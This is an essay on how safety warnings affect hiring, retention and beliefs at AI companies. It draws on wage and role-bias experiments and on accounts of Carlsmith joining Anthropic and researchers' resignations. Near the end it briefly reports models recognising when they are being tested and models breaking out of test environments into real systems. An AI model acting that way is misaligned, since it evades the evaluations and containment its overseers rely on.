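Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that actors and opera singers earned exorbitant sums partly because the public looked down on their work. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for the same pattern in Switzerland. They asked people to rate industries from very moral to very immoral and compared the ratings with wages. They expected people to rate weapons manufacture, tobacco wholesaling and lending, among others, as immoral.

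After adjusting for differences such as workers' experience and duties, Schneider and colleagues found that wages were 7% to 15% higher for each standard deviation increase in an industry's perceived immorality (a typical difference between industries). The estimate depended on which industries they included and who rated them, and the 95% confidence intervals ran from 2% to 23%. Because weapons factories may differ from other workplaces in ways the wage data don't capture, they also created small job markets in a laboratory.

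In one experiment, 240 people named the wage at which they would write advice for a stranger. For some, the job was to give dishonest advice that could cost the stranger money and deprive a UNICEF fund of a malaria treatment. Everyone had earlier played a game in which they could gain by lying. Those who lied for gain offered to do the dishonest job 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. When the job was to give honest advice, almost everyone offered.

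People might have refused the dishonest job to prevent harm, since some refused jobs stayed empty. A second experiment, with 354 participants, ruled that out by having a computer fill every job that people refused. The job was to choose a false statement about gun deaths and move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Most participants thought this was unethical. Workers could give up 0.2 Swiss francs of their own pay to move less money, but the computer never moved less.

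This job offered the same chance to do good as a similar one that moved money to the gun-safety charity, so anyone who cared only about results should have been equally keen on both. But people who hadn't lied for gain in the game offered to do the harmful job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had. One participant quit the experiment and gave up its pay, knowing that this would not change the final donations, much as Bernard Williams's chemist, George, refused the job at the weapons laboratory.

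When people with stronger scruples refused the harmful job, they left it to people, or a computer, less likely to limit the damage. Across the harmful and helpful versions of the job, those with stronger scruples paid for the better outcome 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. Still, workers who took the harmful job moved less money about a third of the time. Workers in the helpful job paid to do extra good half as often. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this difference and cautiously suggest that higher wages made generosity easier to afford or that people were making up for having taken the job.

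| Experiment | People | Effect on pay or applications | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burbano, Mechanical Turk | 434 | Charity message lowers pay asked by 1.8 cents | 3.7 cents lower to 0.1 higher |
| Burbano, Elance | 79 | Social message lowers bids by $58 | $16 to $100 lower |
| Hedblom and colleagues, job letters | 1,103 | Charity sentences raise applications by 8 points | 3 to 14 points higher |
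| Schneider and colleagues, dishonest advice | 240 | Wages 2.6 francs higher than for honest advice | 1.7 to 3.4 francs higher |
| Schneider and colleagues, gun charities | 354 | Wages 0.5 francs higher than for neutral work | 0.2 to 0.8 francs higher |

The helpful job in the gun experiment did not attract more scrupulous people, and employers could not pay less for it than for neutral work. That seems to conflict with Burbano's results and those of Hedblom and colleagues. A possible explanation is that workers in the laboratory already trusted the people paying them, so they learned nothing from a good cause about how an employer would treat them. If so, part of what looks like attraction to a mission in other studies is attraction to a decent employer.

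### Two predictions for a company that warns of danger

A company that calls its own product dangerous gives applicants reasons both to come and to stay away. It tells someone who wants to reduce the danger that there is work for her to do. It also tells her that by joining she would take part in creating that danger. Schneider and colleagues assume that people subtract their effort and their distaste for the work from the wage, and take the job if what remains beats their next-best option. Adding the good that someone expects to do gives

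net value = extra pay − distaste for taking part + value of reducing the danger,

where extra pay is measured against her next-best job, with any difference in effort already taken off. She accepts if the total is above zero.

Suppose an engineer could earn $50,000 a year more at an AI company than elsewhere. She would give up $80,000 a year to avoid helping to build something dangerous, and $60,000 a year for the chance to make it safer. A safety job at the company is worth $30,000 a year more to her than working elsewhere (50 − 80 + 60), so she takes it. A sales job, where she doesn't expect to reduce the danger, is worth $30,000 less (50 − 80), so she declines it. Before she heard the warning that the technology was dangerous, she would have taken either job.

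Warnings are therefore likely to affect which jobs people take within a company as well as which company they join. Worried people are more likely to join safety teams, and people who don't believe the warnings are more likely to take other jobs. There will be exceptions, since someone who thinks a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones may also see capabilities work as a way to reduce the danger.

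A company that warns of danger should be able to hire for less and lose fewer people if attraction is the stronger effect overall. If repulsion is stronger, it should have to pay more, as the Swiss industries with bad reputations seem to. Schneider and colleagues point out that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have told regulators and shareholders that their image makes it hard to recruit.

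Very high pay can hide both effects. If the engineer's extra pay were $1 million a year, she would accept either the safety job or the sales job. An outsider who saw her join couldn't tell whether the warning had attracted her, repelled her or made no difference.

### Who moves where

Data from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals, give some idea of what happens in practice. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the firm's figures for people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to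 1 in Anthropic's favor.

The other set of data came from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025 Anthropic gained 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind gained about 12 for each departure in spring 2023, but only about 2 by the third quarter of 2026.

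Anthropic has built much of its reputation on warnings about AI, so its success in hiring and retention is what we would expect if danger attracts more people than it repels. At the least, the warnings have not stopped it from hiring. But its lead over DeepMind in retention comes to only about two people, since Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and its group of recruits probably numbered about a hundred. Its lead over OpenAI is harder to dismiss.

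The destinations of people who leave DeepMind don't suggest that warnings matter most to them either. Over the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's leaders talk much less about danger than Anthropic's do, yet Meta attracted almost as many of these researchers. We can't tell from these percentages whether Anthropic would have drawn far more people if Meta had offered less money, or far fewer if Anthropic had never talked about safety.

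Nolan also talked to three current and two former DeepMind employees. They blamed the departures on rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish some research. Some staff do seem to have left because DeepMind's mission changed, but the mission they missed was open-ended science.

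### Growth, prestige and the offers of 2025

Fast growth raises a company's ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are no more loyal. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and loses 100 a year. To grow by 100, it must hire 200 people, which gives a ratio of 2. To grow by 1,000 with the same 100 departures, it must hire 1,100, which gives a ratio of 11.

According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. Combined with the ratios for 2025, those rates imply that for every 100 such staff at the start of a year, Anthropic lost about 7 and OpenAI about 21. If Anthropic had lost people at OpenAI's rate, its growth would still have given it a ratio of about 8. So growth explains some of Anthropic's lead, but people also seem to have left it less often. (This is a rough calculation, since the growth rates are averages over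 several years.)

Growth can also lower the departure rate. If a company's headcount grows by 152% in a year, at least six in ten of its employees at the end of that year have been there for less than a year. These new employees have had little time to become disillusioned, and most of their shares have yet to vest.

Prestige also attracts people, whatever they think about danger. SignalFire's own researchers said that some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving team for rivals to recruit from. Successful laboratories then find it easier to recruit, because researchers want strong colleagues and enough computing power to test their ideas. A new laboratory may not be able to make up for this with money alone. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised about $2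 billion in 2025, but in January 2026 it was losing researchers, at least one of them to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign of how hard it is for new laboratories to compete with established ones.

Meta's hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025 was the best natural test of whether a mission can compete with money. Zuckerberg often made personal offers to leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Amodei said he would not match Meta's very large offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to the trade-news site OODA Loop, he added that employees were staying anyway.

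Zeki's figures for 2025 support him. But staying at Anthropic was not necessarily a financial sacrifice. When its shares began trading in November 2026, its staff held awards averaging $43.9 million each. Someone who turned down Meta may have done so out of conviction or because she expected Anthropic's shares to rise, and staying could have made her rich in either case. Staff who believed that Anthropic would build the most powerful AI had both reasons. To separate them, a researcher would need to know what each person was offered, what her shares were worth to her at the time, and what she thought about the danger before the offer arrived.

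### From data entry to AI research

Burbano warns against applying the results directly to firms whose staff work in-house for years. The size of the effect is especially hard to generalize. The Mechanical Turk workers accepted 12% less pay, which came to less than two cents each, while 12% of OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million would be $180,000. The experiment can't show whether people would give up the same percentage of higher pay or only an amount they would hardly notice.

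A few sentences about a company's mission probably matter less to an AI researcher than to someone answering a Craigslist advertisement. The Craigslist applicant had never heard of the firm, so much of what she knew about it came from the letter. A researcher with several offers knows people at each company, has read its papers and can ask why the last safety team left, so she may ignore a company's mission statement even if she cares a great deal about its mission.

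The effect may also be stronger in a long career than in a short online job. Burbano suggests that people care more about an employer's character when others know where they work and when the job becomes part of how they see themselves. That is speculation, but it fits the AI industry, where researchers socialize with one another and argue online about each other's employers. Wealth may matter too. In the gun experiment, workers were more likely to pay to limit the harm when market wages were higher. If that carries over to AI companies, staff who have already sold shares should be more willing to act on their consciences than colleagues whose shares haven't vested.

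The largest difference is that people in the laboratory mostly agreed about what was wrong, while AI researchers disagree about whether their work is dangerous at all. Only 12% of participants thought it ethical to take money from the gun-safety charity and give it to the National Rifle Association. But a very scrupulous engineer who holds the normal-technology view will happily join a company that warns about AI, because she thinks the warnings are mistaken. So if warnings repel people, an AI company would mainly lose applicants who believe the warnings and object to taking part. The people who came instead might be just as honest, but they would be less likely to think the danger was real.

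None of these experiments tested an employer that says its own product could kill people and presents the job as a way to help prevent that. An AI company could run that test cheaply by randomly assigning candidates to receive recruiting emails that describe the danger or ones that describe only the benefits. It would have to count applications for safety, research and sales jobs separately, because a warning could attract safety applicants and deter sales applicants without changing the total.

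## Whether a job changes what its holder believes

Surveys of AI workers can't show whether people already shared their company's view of the danger when they joined or came to share it at work, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to join. If the company mostly hires people who already agree with it, working there probably won't change her judgement much. If people come to agree after they arrive, then in two years she may no longer notice the things that worry her today.

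Lawyers tend to overrate their own side's chances, but they also choose which side to work for, so the job itself may not be the cause. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, removed that choice by randomly assigning 391 law students to roles in a classroom exercise. They acted as the government's lawyers, the defendant's lawyers or judges in a mock Supreme Court case. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than one in five of the defendant's. In most classes, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less.

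### Debaters and litigants

Law students are still learning their trade, so evidence from competitive debaters is also useful. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports experiments at four international debating competitions with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organisers announced a motion, assigned sides at random and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters answered questions, with prize money for accuracy. They estimated how likely particular factual claims were to be true, such as the claim that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. They also estimated how likely one side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, so that a debater's confidence in her own ability couldn't affect the answer.

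At the start of the debating competitions, people who would later argue opposite sides of a motion had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were 7.2 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited it. They were also 5.9 points apart on who would win in the other rooms. During an hour of debate, they learned new arguments for the other side, but neither gap reliably narrowed, and most of the gap on facts remained the next day. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side also got higher marks, so an employer may have reason to value people who believe its pitch.

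The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein had found a similar effect in bargaining. They and their colleagues gave students the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver who had hit him. They randomly assigned each student to one side and asked them to guess what a judge would award. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that in the first experiment, the motorcyclist's side guessed $14,527 more than the driver's side, a gap of nearly half the actual award of $30,560. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people weighing information selectively.

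A later version varied when the students learned their role. Those who knew it before they read the file disagreed much more than those who found out afterwards. The reasoning behind the experiment, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* with broadly similar results, though Schwardmann and colleagues put the average effect at about half the original. For someone considering a job at an AI company, this suggests reading the arguments about risk before she accepts the offer.

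The people in these studies seem to have meant what they said. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* found that people affiliated with an interested party gave similar judgements in public and in private, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Warnings about the bias don't help much. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) discusses work in which students who learned about the bias expected their opponents to have it but thought themselves immune.

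| What researchers tried | Effect on the bias |
| --- | --- |
| Reminding people to answer as neutral observers (Spamann) | None detectable |
| Telling people about the bias (Babcock and colleagues) | None |
| Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 (Schwardmann and colleagues) | No clear change |
| Comparing more and less experienced debaters (Schwardmann and colleagues) | Gap on facts about 4 points instead of 10, with no difference in confidence |
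| Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case (Babcock and colleagues) | Gap in guesses about the award fell from $21,783 to $4,676 |

Listing weaknesses is easy to do, but it has had mixed results in later studies. Stark and Milyavsky tried it with 468 law students and found that it improved the students' predictions of the award but did not change their biased sense of what would be fair. Other researchers tried it with practising lawyers in real cases and found no benefit. An engineer's view of her job also combines a prediction (how likely a catastrophe is) with a judgement of fairness (whether anyone may impose that risk), and the exercise might correct only the prediction.

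It is hard to say how far these findings apply to an AI company. The effects among debaters were about a fifth as large as those in comparable laboratory studies, which is a reason to discount the lawsuit figures. Most engineers, unlike salespeople and policy staff, also don't spend their days arguing for their employer. But the effect of a job could be stronger because it lasts years rather than an afternoon, and employees have friends at the company and own shares in it.

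Even a small shift could matter. Each side in the debates moved about half the 7.2 points away from neutral. Suppose an engineer thinks that speeding up AI does net harm if there is more than a 4% chance that the dangerous view is right. A fall from 7% to 3.5% would then be enough to make the same job look beneficial. (Beliefs that start so low may well move less than beliefs near 50%, which is where most of the debaters' answers were.)

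### Moral disengagement

Someone can also keep all her beliefs about the danger but stop feeling that they apply to her. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. People usually avoid doing what they think is wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it. Bandura described eight ways people escape that self-condemnation without changing their standards, three of which are easy to imagine at an AI company.

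A euphemism gives a harmful act a harmless name. An engineer who fears that her company's next model could escape human control may find it easier to tell friends that she "builds tools". Diffused responsibility means the work is split among so many people that nobody feels responsible for it. One person cleans the data, another keeps the chips running, a manager approves the release, and each can add that somebody else would have done the same. 80,000 Hours answers that there is a strong common-sense case against doing work you believe is harmful, even if it would get done anyway. A favourable comparison makes an act look acceptable by comparing it with something worse. A researcher who would never defend a race to superintelligence on its merits may defend her company's part in it by describing what a less careful rival would do.

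"It is just a tool" and "others would be worse" can therefore both ease a person's conscience, but either can also be true. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a view close to the first after studying the question for years, and some rivals do have weaker safeguards. Bandura's theory explains why such claims are comforting, but that doesn't show they are false. A better test is whether the speaker accepts that the claim could turn out to be wrong. If she says that others would be worse, she should be able to name them and say what they do worse, and she should take an interest when they improve. Critics should be careful too, because they can dismiss a good argument as rationalising as easily as a bad one.

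### Decent employees and a reckless company

Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher interested in AI risk, has argued that an AI company could act irresponsibly even if all its employees were decent people. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so bankruptcy and the end of the world would be equally bad for one that cared only about money. If, to use invented figures, racing ahead brought a 5% chance of destroying the world and going slowly brought a 10% chance of bankruptcy, such a company should race, even though every employee would rather lose their job than die.

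The employees might not stop it. The company may have hired people who don't believe in the danger, or who believe in it but are too shy to speak up. It may confine knowledge of the danger to one team that has little contact with the others and never quite gets the resources it needs. People who object may also be unable to coordinate. An engineer who refuses alone to work on a model risks her job, and the company replaces her, probably with someone less skilled. The work would stop if a hundred engineers refused together, but the model may get built while each waits to see whether the others will refuse.

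Nobody has to plan any of this, because companies that happen to hire agreeable people and keep awkward information contained may grow faster than the rest. Kovařík offered these mechanisms as proof that such an outcome is possible, and didn't claim that they explain most of what AI companies do. He allowed that life inside a company might even make the company more responsible overall.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thinks most staff there treat their job as just a job, doubted that the company needed to suppress anyone. He knew of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, it had arguably fired for acting on beliefs about extinction, and he called the circumstances complicated. He thought others had done as much and kept their jobs. He said worried people mostly left because they felt sidelined or unhappy, and many never applied. A reader replied that OpenAI had in effect filtered out people with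 strong views on safety. That seems a fair description of the result, whether or not anyone intended it. This is also selection, since nobody in Gao's account changed their mind.

Another participant thought Kovařík had overlooked a simpler explanation, that the staff share the company's goals. On this view, they support a risky decision that keeps the company in business because they expect less responsible people to gain power if it goes bankrupt.

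The discussion also raised the problem that claims of hidden hiring filters are hard to disprove. If a company has no policy of rejecting worried applicants, a critic can say that it rejects them through "culture fit", and if that claim fails, through something subtler. The suspicion has some basis, since employers sometimes discriminate against women without any written rule, but someone who keeps proposing subtler mechanisms can find a hidden filter anywhere. Some of Kovařík's mechanisms are easier to check than others. By November 2026, for example, staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether their companies could ever safely release their strongest models, so news of the danger had evidently spread beyond one isolated team.

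### Engineers who raised concerns

Keeping a belief is of limited use to someone who can't act on it. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers on whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Three people worried about putting others out of work.

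Employers' responses depended largely on how much of their business the concern called into question. One engineer reported a possible fault in software for construction cranes, and the company launched a big investigation and found a data-entry error. Another suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand and was told that nobody had asked for it. A third, who worked on fraud prevention at a payday lender, objected to payday lending itself, which he said was "not really a concern you can raise." He saw no point in telling the founders he would leave unless they shut down, because he thought they would let him go.

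An engineer who finds a security hole in a chatbot is like the first of these people, and one who thinks her company shouldn't build superintelligence is like the last. Widder and colleagues found that money worries, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and the organisation's incentives limited what people could do. The respondents volunteered, some through online forums about software ethics, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Few were in the position of a sought-after AI researcher, who can usually find another job but may have far more to lose by leaving.

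IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as one that monitors citizens. That question was hypothetical and broad enough to cover some reasonable security measures, so the result doesn't show that three-quarters would build whatever they were asked to.

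In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), people who work on AI fairness described "ethical fatigue", the exhaustion of repeatedly raising a concern while managers put speed first. Someone in that state may stop speaking up without having changed her mind, and from outside she would look the same as a colleague who had been persuaded.

### Good arguments and precautions

Colleagues may also change a person's mind because they are right. 80,000 Hours warns readers about social pressure at AI companies, but concedes that coworkers might improve a reader's beliefs with good arguments. Insiders see evidence that outsiders don't, and a newcomer who never updated on it would be reasoning badly. Colleagues' influence doesn't always make people complacent, either. At a company full of people who talk about extinction, a recruit could become more frightened than the evidence justifies.

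Being persuaded can feel much the same as drifting along with colleagues, but some signs help tell them apart. Someone who has learned something can usually say which argument or result changed her mind, and an outsider can then try to find fault with it. She should also find the argument convincing when an employee of a rival company uses it to defend that company. If her estimate of the danger has halved and she can't say why, the most likely cause is her colleagues' influence.

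She can make such changes visible by writing down, before she joins, her conditions for leaving, how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and why, and the weaknesses in her case for taking the job. The lawsuit experiments give some support for doing this early, though nobody has tested it on people joining AI companies. The conditions need to be specific. "If the company releases a model that failed its own safety tests" leaves her much less room for reinterpretation later than "if the company stops taking safety seriously." Her conditions should also cover a change of duties, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles.

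80,000 Hours suggests that, besides keeping friends outside the company, researchers could spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. A researcher could give one of these outsiders a copy of her written conditions for leaving, and the outsider could ask about them once a year. If a condition has been met, she need not resign immediately, since the condition may have been a poor one or circumstances may have changed. But she would have to explain to someone who owns no shares in the company why she is staying.

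## People who joined, stayed or resigned, and their reasons

In autumn 2025, before starting at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a long account of why he was moving there from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and what might make him quit. Accounts like his are useful for showing what can happen and why, though not how often.

### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

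Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for nearly seven years and eventually led a team studying how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left for Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which people in the industry call a constitution or model spec. His old job had given him unusual freedom to write, and he thought Anthropic had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction.

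Carlsmith himself raised the objection that most of the danger probably comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, so better instructions may not help much, just as a better contract doesn't restrain someone who intends to break it. He gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying. The job suited his training, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how they worked.

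Carlsmith also thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because he felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without it. He acknowledged that this test makes it easy to forget that Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that imaginary world, and he distrusted any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing even when that would severely damage it. But his decision didn't depend on whether Anthropic did more good than harm. By default, an employee strengthens whatever her organisation is doing, so someone who joins a harmful one needs a reason to think that her own work will counteract the harm. Carlsmith knew people doing safety work at organisations he trusted less than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there.

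Before he started, he negotiated what he could say publicly. He would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything about his own work there. On other subjects, including AI, he could write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and he would keep the company's communications staff informally updated. He expected confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to restrict him further, and said that if he couldn't write roughly as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. This condition is more specific than most people set, but two years among Anthropic's staff could weaken it by changing what he wants to write, a risk he acknowledged.

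Readers objected most to the shares. One argued that a person whose job includes judging whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, especially for a decision as large as dropping out of the AI race, but that he would accept the shares for now. He wanted money to give away, to support his family and possible children, and to have the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to live so that he could comfortably quit or see the shares lose their value, and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

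Another Anthropic employee said that, as far as they noticed, the value of their shares had never affected them when they argued internally for something commercially costly. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that sways them. The employee conceded that outsiders could reasonably suspect this, but thought that friends, status and the fear of hurting colleagues' feelings biased them far more than money did. The experiments on lawsuits and debating give both of them some support, since people didn't notice their own bias and were biased even with no shares at stake.

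Some staff plan to give away most of their shares, and one said that Anthropic matches early employees' share donations three to one, on up to half of their holdings. This makes greed a less likely motive, but the conflict of interest remains, because someone who intends to spend $10 million on preventing malaria still has a reason to want the share price to rise. Since Anthropic's shares began trading, a year after Carlsmith arrived, anyone there who judges safety has had far more money at stake than most readers of that exchange would have guessed.

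Carlsmith also wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would. A reader asked what conditions would call for that. It's the obvious question for anyone who joins on these terms, and it's harder to answer than when to resign, which an employee can do alone.

### Five earlier resignations

Carlsmith knew that other people who worried about AI had already worked at these companies and left. The best-known departures before Coxon's were from OpenAI in 2024 and from both companies in February 2026.

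| Person | Job | Main complaint | What they gave up or risked | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it neared AGI | Vested shares worth about $1.7 million | It later let him keep them |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence | Safety was losing out to products | Leadership of the team | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do |
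| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior adviser on readiness for AGI, OpenAI | He wanted independence and fewer limits on publishing | A senior post with access to decision-makers | It offered to support his later work |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Leader of a safeguards research team, Anthropic | People find it hard to act on their values under pressure | His research career, at least for a time | It thanked him and said he had not been its head of safety |
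| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Her job | It had already promised that advertisements wouldn't affect answers |

Leike wrote that building machines smarter than people was inherently dangerous, and that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He left OpenAI and within two weeks had joined Anthropic to continue his safety research. He had concluded that OpenAI was the wrong place for this work, but he evidently did not think the same of every company racing to build powerful AI.

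Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 hoping it would become more careful as its models grew stronger. In 2024, he told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. When he left, he refused to sign the company's exit agreement, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. He ultimately kept the shares, but he couldn't have known that when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project.

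Brundage's reasons were more mixed. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either, though he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. His more personal reasons were that the company restricted what he could publish and that he thought an employee couldn't be an impartial voice on policy. Either of these could also lead a researcher to leave a drug company or a bank.

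Sharma and Hitzig resigned in the same week, but for different reasons. Sharma feared catastrophe, though in his letter he described AI as only one of several connected crises that put the world in peril. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for Anthropic, to let values govern actions. This criticism is almost impossible to check because he named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong. His plans after leaving included studying poetry.

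Hitzig made a much more concrete complaint in The New York Times. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, she wrote, and a company that sells advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She feared that OpenAI might already be compromising its principles to keep people using the product. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run.

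That argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Hitzig compared OpenAI with Facebook, and an engineer at a social network could have written much the same essay fifteen years ago. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can therefore have a strong reason to resign. A company wouldn't prevent such resignations by persuading its staff that AI won't cause human extinction, and a journalist would be wrong to count Hitzig among the insiders who left because they feared it would.

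### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon already knew about the danger of AI when he took jobs in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a mathematically gifted schoolboy, about a decade before he resigned at 27. Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers and had never been their loudest critic.

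He announced his resignation in seven posts on X on Tuesday, 8 September. Forlini (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) both give that date. The copy of the first post in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, is stamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September, when it was still Tuesday in California. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, published a day before Forlini's article in the same magazine, incorrectly dates the posts to Monday.

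Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He gave a different reason for each company's failure. OpenAI's staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

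If he is right, engineers at the two companies would need different reasons to change course. An OpenAI engineer who has never thought hard about extinction might do so after hearing a good argument. An Anthropic engineer already believes the argument and treats it as the reason to hurry, so more warnings wouldn't change her mind. She would need evidence that someone else could be trusted, or an agreement that made trust less necessary.

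Coxon's view of OpenAI fits what Leo Gao, who works there, said: that most colleagues treat their work as just a job. It fits OpenAI's leaders less well. The day before Coxon resigned, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, only hours before Coxon's thread. Perhaps Coxon was describing the ordinary researchers he worked with, or OpenAI had changed since he left that spring. His knowledge of Anthropic was also only four months old.

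*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread, records that Coxon thought the answer might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also objected to who was deciding, writing that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next Web, 2026), and he asked other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions.

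In Axios' *Scoop*, an interview the day after he resigned, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen next, since people under pressure to race end up cutting corners or skipping oversight steps. He was also troubled that models now routinely recognise when people are testing them. And he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

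### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he gave up his whole award. If the award followed the standard four-year schedule, an eighth of it would have vested two months later, in November, the month Anthropic's shares began trading. He could have waited, taken the money and written the same seven posts. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation.

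That partly answers one form of the charge that the warnings are marketing. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had some wealth when he left, and what he said could raise or lower the value of those shares. The size of the Anthropic award isn't public, so we know what fraction he gave up but not whether the sum was life-changing.

Critics also pointed to his short stay. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Some reports had him starting in July, which doesn't fit the four months he gave. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained of lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and suspected that they originated in an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Marcus's defence of Coxon carries weight because he thinks the extinction warning is absurd.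 He pointed out that Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for over two years and could speak to what people at both companies commonly thought. Those people may still be wrong about AI, and some of what Coxon said lay outside his expertise.

The resignation was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo sensibly treats this as an ordinary press embargo. Coxon would have had reason to plan for maximum attention whether or not he sincerely thought everyone's life was at risk, so the planning isn't evidence of his sincerity either way.

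By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. paddo attributes the difference to colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written. The timing must have helped too. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) noted that both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

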